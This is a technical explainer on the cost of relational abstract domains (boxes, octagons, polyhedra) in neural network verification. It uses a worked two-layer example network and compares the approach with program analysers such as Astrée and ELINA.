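# The cost of tracking relations between neurons in neural network verification

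## Abstract domains and the example network

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove, by computation, that a trained neural network behaves correctly on every input from some set. Most of its methods come from program verification, which Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces to a 1949 paper by Alan Turing. Turing proved a factorial routine correct by proving a lemma for each instruction and combining the lemmas. The same approach can be applied to neural networks because they are also programs. They are simple in one respect, since they compute weighted sums and a few standard nonlinear functions in a fixed order, usually without loops.

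A property to prove consists of a precondition, which describes the inputs to consider, and a postcondition, which describes the acceptable outputs. Local robustness is by far the most studied property. It requires the network to give a correctly classified image the same label after any small change to its pixels. A classifier computes one number for each class and picks the class with the largest, so the output for the correct class must exceed the output for each other class on every image the precondition allows. With two classes, this is a single inequality.

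### Why testing cannot prove the property

There are too many possible inputs to run the network on each one. A digit image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) note in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* that even two possible values per pixel would give 2⁷⁸⁴ images, a number with 237 digits. In *AI2*, Gehr, Mirman and colleagues calculate that a perturbation that only brightens 84 pixels of one digit gives more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ images if each intensity is a 64-bit number. If the pixel values are real numbers, the set of images is infinite.

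A better search for counterexamples can refute a property but cannot prove it. Adversarial attacks such as projected gradient descent move an input step by step towards a wrong answer, and a single violation refutes the property. When an attack finds nothing, there may be no violation, or the attack may have missed one. *SoundnessBench* (2024) is a collection of 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples. The networks were trained to answer correctly on most other inputs so that attacks would miss the planted ones. A verification tool that reports a proof of a property with a planted counterexample has an error in it. The field's current competition uses a benchmark of the same name and design, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026).

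### Computing with sets

Abstract interpretation, which Cousot and Cousot introduced in 1977, works with sets of values instead of single inputs. An analyser runs the network once on a shape that encloses all the inputs and obtains a shape that encloses all the outputs. If every point in the output shape satisfies the postcondition, so does every output the network can produce for those inputs.

An **abstract domain** is a family of shapes, such as boxes or polyhedra, that an analyser uses to enclose all values the variables can take. The **interval domain**, or box domain, keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each variable, so its shapes in two dimensions are rectangles with sides parallel to the axes. The far more expressive polyhedra domain contains every set that finitely many linear inequalities over the variables can describe, but it requires too much computation for network layers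 of realistic width.

An **abstract transformer** is the rule that turns a shape enclosing an operation's inputs into a shape enclosing its outputs. The transformer F of an operation f is **sound** if F(A) contains f(x) for every shape A in the domain and every point x in A, so a sound transformer never leaves out a value that can occur. Applying two sound transformers in sequence is also sound, because the shape produced by the first contains every value the second operation can receive. This is Turing's joining of lemmas in another form, and it lets an analyser use one rule for each kind of operation, whatever the network. The scheme has changed little since researchers first applied it to networks. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) also replaces each affine map and each activation function with an abstract transformer.

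With boxes, an analyser stores a lower and an upper bound for each neuron and passes through the network once. To find the lower bound of a weighted sum, it uses the lower bound of each variable with a positive weight and the upper bound of each variable with a negative weight. To find the upper bound, it uses the opposite bound of each variable. For an increasing function, it applies the function to both bounds.

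Soundness proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Singh and colleagues point out that two earlier verifiers, from 2017 and 2018, were unsound for floating-point arithmetic, so they could miss real violations.

The final shape in a sound analysis may also contain points that no input produces, so a failed check does not show that the claim is false. Gehr and colleagues illustrate this with four input points, (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), and the map y1 = 2·x1 − x2, y2 = x2. On these points y1 takes the values −1, 1, −1 and 2, so the claim y1 ≥ −2 is true. The smallest box around the points is [0, 2] × [1, 3]. It contains the point (0, 3), where y1 equals −3, so the box analysis cannot confirm the claim. Gehr and colleagues also draw a polyhedron around the points, with x2 ≤ 2·x1 + 1 as one of its sides. That inequality excludes (0, 3) and gives y1 ≥ −1, which proves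 the claim.

The polyhedron has an inequality that involves both variables, and the box does not. A **relational domain** records dependencies between variables as well as the range of each. The box domain is non-relational. In an example from Albarghouthi, the pairs (x, x) with x between 0 and 1 form a line segment, and the smallest box around that segment is the whole unit square. He also describes a small network that negates its input and adds the result to the input, so its output is always 0. For inputs in [0, 1], the box analysis returns [−1, 1] because the rule for addition uses only the intervals [−1, 0] and [0, 1], without the information that both values come from the same input.

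### Layers and unstable neurons

A network layer with m inputs and n neurons computes ReLU(W·x + b), where x is the vector of inputs, the n × m matrix W holds the weights, and the vector b holds one constant, the bias, for each neuron. W·x + b is an affine map, which computes a weighted sum of the inputs plus the bias for each neuron. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, then replaces each negative entry with 0 and leaves the others unchanged, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z) for a single number z. In a fully connected, or dense, layer, every neuron takes every output of the previous layer as input. The **width** of a layer is its number of neurons, and the **depth** of a network is its number of layers. The last layer often applies only the affine map, without ReLU.

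The image of a polyhedron under an affine map is again a polyhedron, so a relational domain can handle affine maps without losing precision. ReLU is harder because it bends at zero. Suppose the analyser has computed the range [l, u] for a ReLU's input. If l ≥ 0, the output equals the input, and if u ≤ 0, the output is 0. In both cases the neuron is stable and behaves as a linear function, which even a fairly simple relational shape can represent exactly, as *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) notes. An **unstable neuron** is a ReLU neuron whose computed input range contains both negative and positive values. The definition uses the computed range, so if a loose analysis reports a lower bound of −0.5 for an input that never falls below 0.1, the neuron counts as unstable and the analyser has to approximate it.

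An exact treatment would split on the sign of every unstable input. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, calls the two cases the phases of the neuron. Once the phases of all neurons are fixed, the network is linear over the inputs in question, and a linear-programming solver can check a property made of linear inequalities. But k unstable neurons have up to 2ᵏ combinations of phases. Good search methods discard many of them early, but no known method avoids exponential growth in all cases, since robustness verification for ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) recall in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*. Verifiers for large networks therefore approximate the unstable neurons, and as a result fail to prove some true properties.

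### The triangle relaxation

The tightest convex approximation of a single ReLU is a triangle when its input can be either negative or positive. Suppose the input x lies in [l, u], with l < 0 < u, and the output is y = max(0, x). Over this range, the graph consists of two line segments, one from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and one from (0, 0) to (u, u). Any convex set that contains the graph must also contain the straight line between its two ends, and hence the whole triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The triangle is itself convex, so it is the smallest such set.

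Each side of the triangle gives one inequality. The horizontal side gives y ≥ 0, and the side along the diagonal gives y ≥ x. The line through (l, 0) and (u, u) has slope u/(u − l), which gives the upper bound:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ x
- y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

The upper bound is sound. For negative x, the true output is 0, and the right-hand side is at least 0 because x ≥ l. For non-negative x, the inequality x ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l) reduces to x ≤ u after multiplying out and dividing by −l.

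These three inequalities are the **triangle relaxation**. The triangle has a base of length −l on the horizontal axis and a height of u, so its area is −lu/2. For l = −2 and u = 2, the upper bound becomes y ≤ x/2 + 1 and the area is 2. The box around the same graph, with x in [−2, 2] and y in [0, 2], has area 8. The triangle is more precise because two of its inequalities relate y to x. Its area grows with both −l and u, so looser input bounds give a larger triangle, and doubling both bounds quadruples the area.

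Ehlers stated the three inequalities in 2017, using interval arithmetic to compute l and u. He then combined the triangles of all neurons in one linear program and minimised and maximised each neuron's value subject to those constraints. The new ranges were tighter, which gave smaller triangles, and he could repeat the procedure. Each round requires solving two linear programs per neuron, which later methods tried hard to avoid.

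### The example network

Singh and colleagues explain their verifier, DeepPoly, on a network small enough to work out by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of width 2 and two outputs. They give each input, affine sum and ReLU output its own variable, for twelve in all.

| Stage | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Input | x1 in [−1, 1] | x2 in [−1, 1] |
| Layer 1, affine | x3 = x1 + x2 | x4 = x1 − x2 |
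| Layer 1, ReLU | x5 = max(0, x3) | x6 = max(0, x4) |
| Layer 2, affine | x7 = x5 + x6 | x8 = x5 − x6 |
| Layer 2, ReLU | x9 = max(0, x7) | x10 = max(0, x8) |
| Output | x11 = x9 + x10 + 1 | x12 = x10 |

One can think of the inputs as a two-pixel image. The property to prove is that x11 is greater than x12 for every pair of inputs in the square, which would mean that all these images receive the same label.

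The network is simple enough to show directly that the property is true. The outputs are x11 = x9 + x10 + 1 and x12 = x10, so x11 − x12 = x9 + 1. Since x9 is a ReLU output, it is never negative, and the difference is at least 1.

For any two numbers a and b, max(0, a) + max(0, b) is the largest of 0, a, b and a + b. Taking a = x3 and b = x4 shows that x7 is the largest of 0, x3, x4 and 2·x1, since x2 cancels in x3 + x4. None of these exceeds 2, so x7 lies in [0, 2]. It reaches 2 whenever x1 = 1 and reaches 0 at, for example, x1 = −1, x2 = 0. Since x7 is never negative, x9 equals x7, and the true range of x11 − x12 is [1, 3].

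### What the box analysis loses

The interval rules give the following ranges on the same network.

| Variable | True range | Box range |
|---|---|---|
| x3, x4 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x5, x6 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x7 | [0, 2] | [0, 4] |
| x8 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x9 | [0, 2] | [0, 4] |
| x10 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x11 | [1, 5] | [1, 7] |
| x12 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x11 − x12 | [1, 3] | [−1, 7] |

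The neurons that compute x5, x6 and x10 are unstable, each with the input range [−2, 2], and the neuron that computes x9 is stable. The box analysis gives exact ranges throughout the first layer. Its first error is at x7, where it adds the upper bounds of x5 and x6 and gets 4. For x7 to equal 4, x5 and x6 would both have to be 2, and so would x3 and x4. Because x3 + x4 = 2·x1, x1 would then be 2, which is outside its range. The box does not record this dependency, which prevents x5 and x6 from both being large. The pairs (x5, x6) that occur fill only the triangle x5 + x6 ≤ 2, half of the square [0, 2] × [0, 2] that the box allows.

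The same missing dependency does not loosen the bounds on x8 = x5 − x6. The difference is largest at (x5, x6) = (2, 0) and smallest at (0, 2), and the network reaches these points at the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1), respectively.

At the output, the box analysis loses precision in a different way. It computes the lower bound of x11 − x12 as the lower bound of x11 minus the upper bound of x12, which is 1 − 2 = −1. Since −1 is not greater than 0, the analysis fails to prove the property. The value 1 for x11 requires x10 = 0, while the value 2 for x12 requires x10 = 2, so the subtraction combines two different values of x10. This happens because the box analysis does not track that x11 and x12 both depend on x10.

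This problem would remain even with the exact output ranges, [1, 5] for x11 and [0, 2] for x12, which give a lower bound of −1 for x11 − x12. Singh and colleagues get the same lower bound with their more precise analysis, which puts x11 in [1, 5.5] and x12 in [0, 2], so subtracting the ranges gives [−1, 5.5]. They obtain a proof only by analysing the difference as a separate variable, so that x10 cancels before they substitute numeric bounds.

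Conversely, the loose range for x7 does not prevent a proof. Once x10 cancels, the difference is x9 + 1, which lies in [1, 5] even with the box range [0, 4] for x9. Proving this property requires the relation between the two outputs, while the relation between x5 and x6 only tightens the upper bound. The slack in x7 could also matter if there were more layers after x7 or if the property depended on its upper bound, because the slack would carry over into every later interval.

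## Sparse dependencies in programs and dense ones in networks

Analysers have been able to use relational domains on ordinary programs with hundreds of thousands of lines of code because most variables in a program are unrelated. A loop counter, for example, depends on the loop's limit and perhaps on an array index, but not on the thousands of other variables. An analyser can therefore record relations only within small groups of variables and lose little or no precision, but a dense network layer has no such groups.

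### Octagons

Miné's *The Octagon Abstract Domain* gives a short program whose analysis needs a relation between two variables. X starts at 10 and Y at 0. While X ≥ 0, a loop subtracts 1 from X and, on some passes, adds 1 to Y. The loop runs eleven times, so Y is at most 11 at the end. A box analysis cannot prove this bound because it tracks the ranges of X and Y separately, and those ranges don't limit how often Y can grow. The proof needs the inequality X + Y ≤ 10, which holds before and after every pass. X equals −1 when the loop ends, so Y ≤ 11.

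The **octagon domain** consists of all sets defined by constraints of the form ±x ± y ≤ c, where x and y are variables and c is a constant. In two dimensions these shapes have at most eight sides. Each pair of variables has four possible constraints, one for each combination of signs, and each variable also has a lower and an upper bound. For n variables that makes 2n(n − 1) + 2n = 2n² constraints.

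An octagon analyser also has to derive the constraints that follow from the ones it has, an operation called **closure**. For example, y − x ≤ 0 and x ≤ 1 together give y ≤ 1, and adding the two upper bounds gives x + y ≤ 2. Miné treats each variable and its negation as two points in a graph, and each constraint as an arrow whose length is its bound c. Chaining constraints then means following arrows, so the shortest path between two points gives the tightest constraint that chaining can produce. A further step combines the bounds on single variables into bounds on sums. Singh, Püschel and Vechev set out the standard algorithm in full in *Making Numerical Program Analysis Fast*. It tries each of the 2n points as a stop between every pair of points, which takes 8n³ updates, so the time grows with the cube of the number of variables.

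Cubic growth is much slower than the polyhedra domain's exponential worst case, but it is still too much for a whole program. For one program Miné analysed, a single octagon over all 14,000 variables would have 392 million constraints, and one full closure would take about 22 trillion updates.

### Packing in Astrée

Miné's programs came from the flight-control software of Airbus planes. The analyser Astrée checks such software for run-time errors like overflows and divisions by zero. Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues (2003) explain in *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* that it uses many octagons, each over a small pack of variables, instead of one octagon over all of them.

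An algorithm chooses the packs before the analysis starts. It goes through the program one block of code at a time and looks at the assignments and conditions in each. If an expression is likely to be linear in at least two variables, the algorithm adds those variables to the block's pack. It also adds loop counters, and it discards any pack that a larger one contains.

The packs were tiny. The largest program Miné reports on has 400,000 lines and 82,000 variables, and the algorithm made 12,964 packs for it, averaging 3.3 variables each. A program of 370 lines had an average of 3.6. Since pack size does not grow with the program, the computation needed for the octagons grows only in proportion to the program's length. On the largest program, octagons reduced false alarms from 804 to 0. They also shortened the analysis from about twenty and a half hours to just under fourteen, because it needed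 fewer passes through the program's main loop.

Because of packing, Astrée does not record relations that arise during the analysis between variables in different packs. Octagons also cannot represent a relation among three variables, such as R = A − Z in an example from Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues. In that example the analysis still finds an upper bound on L − Z, where L is the variable of interest, and this is enough. Miné reports that his team never encountered a false alarm that only a more general linear relation could have removed. Analyzing flight-control code seldom requires relating more than two variables at a time.

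### Blocks that change during the analysis

ELINA, a library from ETH Zurich, finds the groups while the analysis runs. It divides the variables into **blocks** so that no constraint involves variables from two different blocks. Singh and colleagues did this for octagons in 2015, and *Fast polyhedra abstract domain* (Singh, Püschel and Vechev, 2017) extended it to polyhedra. *A Practical Construction for Decomposing Numerical Abstract Domains* (Singh, Püschel and Vechev, 2018) gave a general method that covers both and loses no precision with most of the abstract transformers used in practice.

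An assignment or a test merges all blocks that contain any of its variables. An assignment that overwrites a variable also removes the old constraints on it, so the variable can leave its former block. A join combines the results of two branches of a program. It keeps a block unchanged if both branches have the same constraints on it, and merges all the other blocks into one. It has to merge them because a join can create relations that neither branch had. If x1 ≤ 2 and x2 ≤ 1 in one branch, while x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 3 in the other, then x1 + x2 ≤ 4 holds in both. The joined bounds x1 ≤ 2 and x2 ≤ 3 alone would allow a sum of 5.

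One example program has eight integer variables, each initially between 0 and 100. The analyser starts with the constraints i ≤ n, r ≤ w, lo ≤ hi and e = 0. The program sets t to r + 1, then sets e to 1 if t ≤ n, and finally sets t to lo.

| Point in the program | Blocks |
|---|---|
| Start | {i, n} {r, w} {lo, hi} {e} {t} |
| After t := r + 1 | {i, n} {r, w, t} {lo, hi} {e} |
| After the test t ≤ n | {i, n, r, w, t} {lo, hi} {e} |
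| After the join of the two branches | {i, n, r, w, t, e} {lo, hi} |
| After t := lo | {i, n, r, w, e} {lo, hi, t} |

The join brings e into the large block because e now shows which branch the program took. A polyhedron can record this as t − n + 101·e ≤ 101. For e = 1 the inequality reduces to t ≤ n, and for e = 0 it already follows from the ranges of t and n. The last assignment removes t from the large block. Programs routinely reuse variables in this way, which keeps blocks from growing without limit.

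Most of the computing time goes to the largest block. With 300 variables in a single block, a cubic operation takes time proportional to 300³, or 27 million. With thirty blocks of ten, the time is proportional to 30 × 10³, or 30,000. Splitting the variables into blocks speeds up polyhedra even more, since the time their slowest operation takes can grow exponentially with the size of a block.

The closure can destroy this sparsity. If every variable has bounds, it derives a bound on the sum of every pair, even when the two variables have no real connection. *Sparsity Preserving Algorithms for Octagons* (Jourdan, 2016) gives algorithms that avoid this without losing precision. Neurons always have bounds, so the same problem would arise in a network analyser, but most of the relations in a dense layer are real, and no algorithm can skip them without losing precision.

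### The measured block sizes

Singh, Püschel and Vechev tested their 2017 library on programs from a software verification competition, including Linux device drivers of over 50,000 lines. They report speedups of two to five orders of magnitude over the best existing polyhedra libraries on all the larger programs. In many cases the analysis finished in seconds, while the older libraries ran out of memory or reached the four-hour limit.

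In their 2018 experiments, Singh and colleagues chose thirteen programs that took at least two minutes to analyze with the Parma Polyhedra Library, a standard library that does not split variables into blocks. After every join, they recorded the number of variables and the size of the largest block. The table gives the averages for five of the programs.

| Program | Lines | Variables | Largest block | Time without blocks | Time with blocks |
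|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| usb_core_main0 | 52,152 | 72 | 11 | 4,003 s | 29 s |
| net_fddi_skfp | 30,186 | 88 | 9 | 6,142 s | 4.4 s |
| firewire_firedtv | 14,506 | 25 | 4 | 331 s | 0.2 s |
| net_ppp | 15,744 | 58 | 28 | 10,530 s | 891 s |
| p13_l53 | 5,816 | 342 | 10 | out of memory | 25 s |

The Parma library failed on eight of the thirteen programs, while the analysis with blocks finished all of them. On the other five, the analysis with blocks was between 12 and 1,527 times as fast. The speedup was smallest on net_ppp, a network driver in which the largest block held almost half of the variables on average. Even the finest possible division would have left an average of 20 variables in its largest block. The method loses most of its advantage when a program does not have small blocks. The 2017 version of ELINA was only about eleven times faster than the Parma library on net_ppp.

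### One dense layer

In the example network, x1 and x2 start in separate blocks because the precondition bounds each one separately. The assignment x3 = x1 + x2 merges the two blocks and adds x3, and x4 = x1 − x2 adds x4. An analyser can treat ReLU as a test on the sign of the input followed by a join. This treatment adds x5 and x6 to the same block. By the last assignment, all twelve variables are in one block. The network never overwrites a variable, so no assignment splits the block.

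Discarding x1 and x2 after the first layer still leaves x3 and x4 related. The sum x3 + x4 equals 2·x1 and the difference x3 − x4 equals 2·x2, so both lie in [−2, 2]. The possible pairs (x3, x4) therefore fill a diamond with half the area of the square that their separate ranges allow.

A diamond of this kind is an octagon in Miné's sense, so the octagon domain can represent it exactly. It can also represent x5 + x6 ≤ 2, the relation that the box analysis lost, and with it the exact bound x7 ≤ 2. Octagons can also prove the property, which the box analysis could not, because x11 − x10 ≥ 1 and x12 = x10 are both octagon constraints and the closure combines them into x11 − x12 ≥ 1. Octagons work well here because every sum in the network has only two terms, with weights of 1 or −1.

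A dense layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons has a million weights, and each nonzero weight makes a neuron depend on an input. Each input can be its own block before the layer, but the first neuron is a weighted sum of all the inputs. If none of its weights is zero, its assignment merges 1,001 variables into one block. The other 999 neurons then join the block one at a time, bringing it to 2,000 variables. Packing does not help, because Astrée's algorithm puts the variables of a linear assignment into the same pack, and the first pack would have 1,001 variables.

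An octagon over 2,000 variables has 8 million constraints, and one closure takes 64 billion updates. A modern computer can do that, but repeating it for every layer of a large network would be slow. The more serious obstacle is that an octagon cannot express a sum of a thousand terms.

Suppose a neuron y is the sum of 1,000 inputs, each in [−1, 1] and independent of the others. An octagon can relate y to only one input at a time. The difference y − x1 is the sum of the other 999 inputs, so it lies in [−999, 999], which is only about 0.2% narrower than the [−1001, 1001] given by the separate ranges of y and x1. With two inputs instead of a thousand, the same constraint narrows the range from [−3, 3] to [−1, 1]. Using all thousand constraints together helps little more. When every input is −1, y is −1,000, but the octagon allows any value up to 998.

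Constraints between two neurons of the same layer are more informative, but they can still give loose bounds. Suppose, ignoring ReLU for simplicity, that 1,000 neurons each add up the same 1,000 inputs, which range from −1 to 1, with random weights of 1 or −1, and the next layer adds up the neurons. Each neuron lies in [−1000, 1000], so a box analysis gives an upper bound of 1,000,000 for the total. When two neurons are added, about half of the inputs cancel, so their sum is at most about 1,000 instead of 2,000. An octagon can record this for every pair, which lowers the bound on the total to about 500,000. The true maximum is only about 25,000, because each input appears in the total with about as many positive as negative signs. Finding that maximum requires a relation among all the neurons at once.

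A polyhedron can express such a relation with a single linear equation, but it would need a block of 2,000 variables, about seventy times the average size of the largest block in net_ppp.

### Networks with fewer connections

A convolutional layer is sparse because each neuron depends only on a small patch of the previous layer. With 3 × 3 patches, a single filter and a 28 × 28 pixel MNIST image, it has at most 7,056 dependencies, compared with 614,656 in a dense layer of the same size. The blocks still merge, because neighbouring neurons share six of their nine inputs and these overlaps form a chain across the whole image. Blocks stay separate only if the patches do not overlap, and the next layer with overlapping patches merges them.

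A convolutional layer has shorter constraints, since each neuron's sum has nine terms instead of 784. Part of this advantage disappears with depth. After two layers a neuron depends on a region of 5 × 5 pixels, after five layers on 11 × 11, and after fourteen layers a neuron near the centre depends on the entire image. Most convolutional layers also take many channels as input, which are versions of the image that the previous layer's filters produced. With 64 channels, a 3 × 3 patch gives a sum of 576 terms.

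Pruning, which removes weights from a trained network, can leave a layer's variables in one block even when few weights remain. If it removed 99% of the weights at random from the layer of 1,000 neurons with 1,000 inputs, each neuron would keep about ten inputs, and all 2,000 variables would still form one block more than 90% of the time. Random pruning breaks the layer into small blocks only when each neuron keeps fewer than about one input on average, which means removing over 99.9% of the weights. Real pruning is not random, and a method designed to keep groups of neurons unconnected would keep their variables in separate blocks. Removing whole neurons makes a layer narrower but leaves it dense.

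A residual connection adds a layer's input to the output of a later layer. This gives each neuron just one more dependency, so it hardly changes the blocks. But the analyser must keep the earlier layer's variables until the addition, instead of discarding them earlier.

Attention, the main component of the transformer networks behind current language models, is harder still. It computes each output as a weighted sum over many or all of the tokens (words or parts of words) in a sequence. It also computes the weights from these tokens, so the sum multiplies variables by other variables. Neither an octagon nor a polyhedron can represent such a product exactly, even in a very small block.

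### The advantage of having no loops

Networks are easier to analyse than programs in one important respect, because programs can have loops. The number of times a loop will run is unknown, so the analyser has to analyse the loop body repeatedly until the constraints stop changing, which is called a fixpoint. The constraints could keep changing forever, so analysers use **widening**, which drops any constraint that keeps getting looser or moves its bound to the next value on a fixed list of thresholds.

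On the program of 400,000 lines, Astrée needed 96 passes through the main loop, and each took 520 seconds. Widening loses precision. Miné describes a program whose output follows an input between −128 and 128 but can change only slowly. The output also stays in this range, but the interval domain finds no finite bound for it, and the octagon domain bounds it only by the first threshold above 144.

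A feed-forward network needs neither step, because the analyser goes through the layers once, in order, and never has to guess a bound that will hold for all later passes. This reduces the work by a factor of about a hundred compared with Astrée's largest program, but the larger blocks increase it by much more. A cubic operation takes 8 million times as much computation on a block of 2,000 variables as on one of 10.

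Assigning each neuron only once also keeps every constraint on it valid until the end of the analysis. In the program with eight variables, the assignment t := lo invalidated all earlier constraints on t, and the analyser had to remove or rewrite them. In a network, the analyser can instead describe each neuron in terms of earlier ones, store that description and reuse it at any later layer.

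## Why the polyhedra domain is infeasible for network layers

Octagons lose so much precision on a dense layer because each of their constraints involves at most two variables. *Automatic discovery of linear restraints among variables of a program* (Cousot and Halbwachs, 1978) introduced the **polyhedra domain**, which represents sets defined by finitely many linear inequalities. Each inequality can involve any number of variables with any weights, so a polyhedron can describe a dense affine layer exactly. The domain gives exact results on the example network, but on wider layers the computation can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

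### Constraints and vertices

The two standard ways to describe a polyhedron are by its constraints and by its generators. The constraints are linear inequalities, written together as A·x ≤ b, with one row of A for each inequality. The generators are the polyhedron's vertices (corner points) and any directions in which it extends forever. Verifiers usually start from a bounded set of inputs, so every later shape is bounded too and the vertices are enough to describe it. The polyhedron is then the set of all weighted averages of its vertices.

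Some operations are easy with constraints and others with vertices. To intersect two polyhedra, an analyser puts their constraints into one list. To find their **convex hull**, the smallest convex set that contains both, it puts their vertices into one list. Affine maps are also easy with vertices, because the analyser only has to map each one. Most libraries therefore store both descriptions and frequently convert one into the other, according to Fouilhé, Monniaux and Périn (2018), in *Efficient Generation of Correctness Certificates for the Abstract Domain of Polyhedra*.

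### The example network with polyhedra

AI2, by Gehr and colleagues, handles the ReLUs of a layer one neuron at a time, with a method that works for any abstract domain. The analyser intersects the current shape with the region where the neuron's input is at least 0 and leaves that part unchanged. It then intersects the original shape with the region where the input is negative and sets the neuron to 0 in that part. Finally, it joins the two parts, which for polyhedra means taking their convex hull. An unstable neuron therefore requires two intersections and a hull. A stable neuron requires no hull, because one of the parts is empty or contains only points where the input is 0.

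The table follows the vertices through the example network.

| Stage | Variables | Vertices |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (x1, x2) | (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) |
| Layer 1, affine | (x3, x4) | (2, 0), (0, 2), (0, −2), (−2, 0) |
| ReLU on x3 | (x5, x4) | (2, 0), (0, 2), (0, −2) |
| ReLU on x4 | (x5, x6) | (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) |
| Layer 2, affine | (x7, x8) | (0, 0), (2, 2), (2, −2) |
| Layer 2, ReLU | (x9, x10) | (0, 0), (2, 0), (2, 2) |
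| Output | (x11, x12) | (1, 0), (3, 0), (5, 2) |

The ReLU on x3 cuts the diamond in half. The right half is a triangle, which is unchanged. Setting x3 to 0 flattens the left half onto the segment from (0, −2) to (0, 2), which is already a side of the triangle, so the hull is the triangle. The ReLU on x4 works the same way and leaves the triangle defined by x5 ≥ 0, x6 ≥ 0 and x5 + x6 ≤ 2. The last constraint is the relation the box analysis lost.

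A weighted sum over a bounded polyhedron reaches its largest and smallest values at vertices, so the ranges can be read from the table. At the three vertices for (x5, x6), the sum x7 is 0, 2 and 2, so its exact range is [0, 2], while the box analysis gave [0, 4]. At the output vertices, x11 − x12 is 1, 3 and 3. The analysis proves the property and finds the true range of the difference, [1, 3].

Polyhedra are not exact on every network, because a convex hull can add points that no input produces. If the analyser kept x3 as a variable alongside x5, the hull for that ReLU would include the triangle relaxation, which contains the point x3 = 0, x5 = 1. But no other convex domain can be more precise on this step, because the hull is the smallest convex set that covers both parts.

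### The vertices of a box

A box over n variables has 2n constraints, two for each variable, and 2ⁿ vertices, one for each combination of lower and upper bounds. For the two inputs of the example network, both numbers are 4. If all 784 pixels of an MNIST image can vary, the box has 1,568 constraints and 2⁷⁸⁴ vertices. Even the perturbation that brightens 84 pixels gives about 2 × 10²⁵ vertices, so an analyser that must list them fails before it reaches the first layer.

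For other shapes, the list of constraints is longer than the list of vertices. The inequality |x1| + … + |xn| ≤ 1 defines the n-dimensional version of the diamond in the table, which has only 2n vertices but takes 2ⁿ linear constraints to describe, one for each combination of signs. Choosing the shorter list would therefore not solve the problem in general, particularly since a single analysis needs both intersections and hulls.

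Fouilhé and colleagues point out that boxes commonly describe a program's inputs, and they built a library that stores only constraints, not vertices. On polyhedra from program analyses, it was about as fast as Apron, a widely used library that stores both. The box for an MNIST image is small when stored as constraints, but the analyser then has to compute affine maps and hulls from constraints, which requires **projection**. Projecting out a variable removes it from the constraints while preserving everything they imply about the other variables.

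For an affine map, the analyser adds an equation for each new neuron and projects out the old variables. The projection is easy when the analyser can solve the equations for the old variables. In the example network, x1 = (x3 + x4)/2 and x2 = (x3 − x4)/2, so substitution turns the four constraints on the inputs into four constraints on x3 and x4. When a layer has fewer neurons than inputs, the neurons do not determine the inputs, so the analyser cannot remove all the old variables by substitution and has to eliminate the rest another way.

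To compute a hull, the library uses the fact that every point x in the hull of two polyhedra is a weighted average, x = α₁·p + α₂·q, where p is in one polyhedron, q is in the other, and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The products α₁·p and α₂·q are not linear, but the analyser can replace each product with a new variable and multiply the constants in the constraints by the weights. This gives a system of linear constraints with 2n + 2 extra variables, and projecting these out gives the hull. For a layer of 1,000 neurons, every hull needs 2,002 extra variables. The analyser can use equations in the system to remove 1,001 of them by substitution, but it then has to eliminate about as many from inequalities.

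### A hull computed by elimination

**Fourier–Motzkin elimination** projects a variable out of a list of inequalities. Each inequality gives a lower bound on the variable, gives an upper bound, or does not contain it. A suitable value for the variable exists exactly when every lower bound is at most every upper bound, so the analyser writes one new inequality for each pair of a lower and an upper bound. It keeps the inequalities without the variable unchanged.

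The last hull in layer 1 of the example network shows how this works. It joins the triangle x5 ≥ 0, x6 ≥ 0, x5 + x6 ≤ 2 with the segment on which x6 = 0 and x5 lies between 0 and 2. With n = 2 there are six extra variables, and equations remove four of them. The remaining two are the weight α of the triangle and the part s of x5 that comes from the triangle. They satisfy seven inequalities:

- two lower bounds on s: s ≥ 0 and s ≥ x5 − 2 + 2α
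- two upper bounds on s: s ≤ x5 and s ≤ 2α − x6
- three inequalities without s: x6 ≥ 0, α ≥ 0 and α ≤ 1

Eliminating s produces 2 × 2 = 4 new inequalities. Three of them are x5 ≥ 0, x6 ≤ 2α and a second copy of α ≤ 1. The fourth is x5 + x6 ≤ 2, because α cancels when we combine s ≥ x5 − 2 + 2α with s ≤ 2α − x6. With the three inequalities that did not contain s, the total is again seven, or six without the duplicate.

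Two of these six constraints give lower bounds on α and one gives an upper bound, so eliminating α produces two new inequalities. One is 0 ≤ 1, which is always true, and the other is x6 ≤ 2, which already follows from x5 ≥ 0 and x5 + x6 ≤ 2. The analyser discards both, leaving the three constraints of the triangle.

In the worst case, half of the n inequalities are lower bounds and half are upper bounds, so one elimination produces n²/4 inequalities. Starting from eight inequalities and splitting evenly every time, five successive eliminations produce 16, 64, 1,024, 262,144 and about 17 billion inequalities.

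Most of these inequalities are redundant. Fouilhé and colleagues note that the number needed to describe a polyhedron grows only exponentially with the number of eliminations, whereas the list that elimination produces can grow doubly exponentially. Their library uses linear programming to test for redundant inequalities after eliminating each variable, and can reuse much of the work from one test in the next. This keeps the lists manageable as long as the polyhedron has a short description.

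### The constraints that remain

A dense layer can produce a polyhedron that needs an enormous number of constraints, even after redundant ones are removed. Suppose the first layer has 20 neurons and 84 pixels vary independently. Before ReLU, the possible values of the neurons form a polyhedron in 20 dimensions. On each of its flat outer faces, 19 pixels vary freely and each of the other 65 stays at one end of its range. Every choice of 19 pixels gives two parallel faces, and different choices give different faces unless the weights satisfy special relations. There are about 3.3 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose 19 pixels out of 84, so the polyhedron needs about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ constraints.

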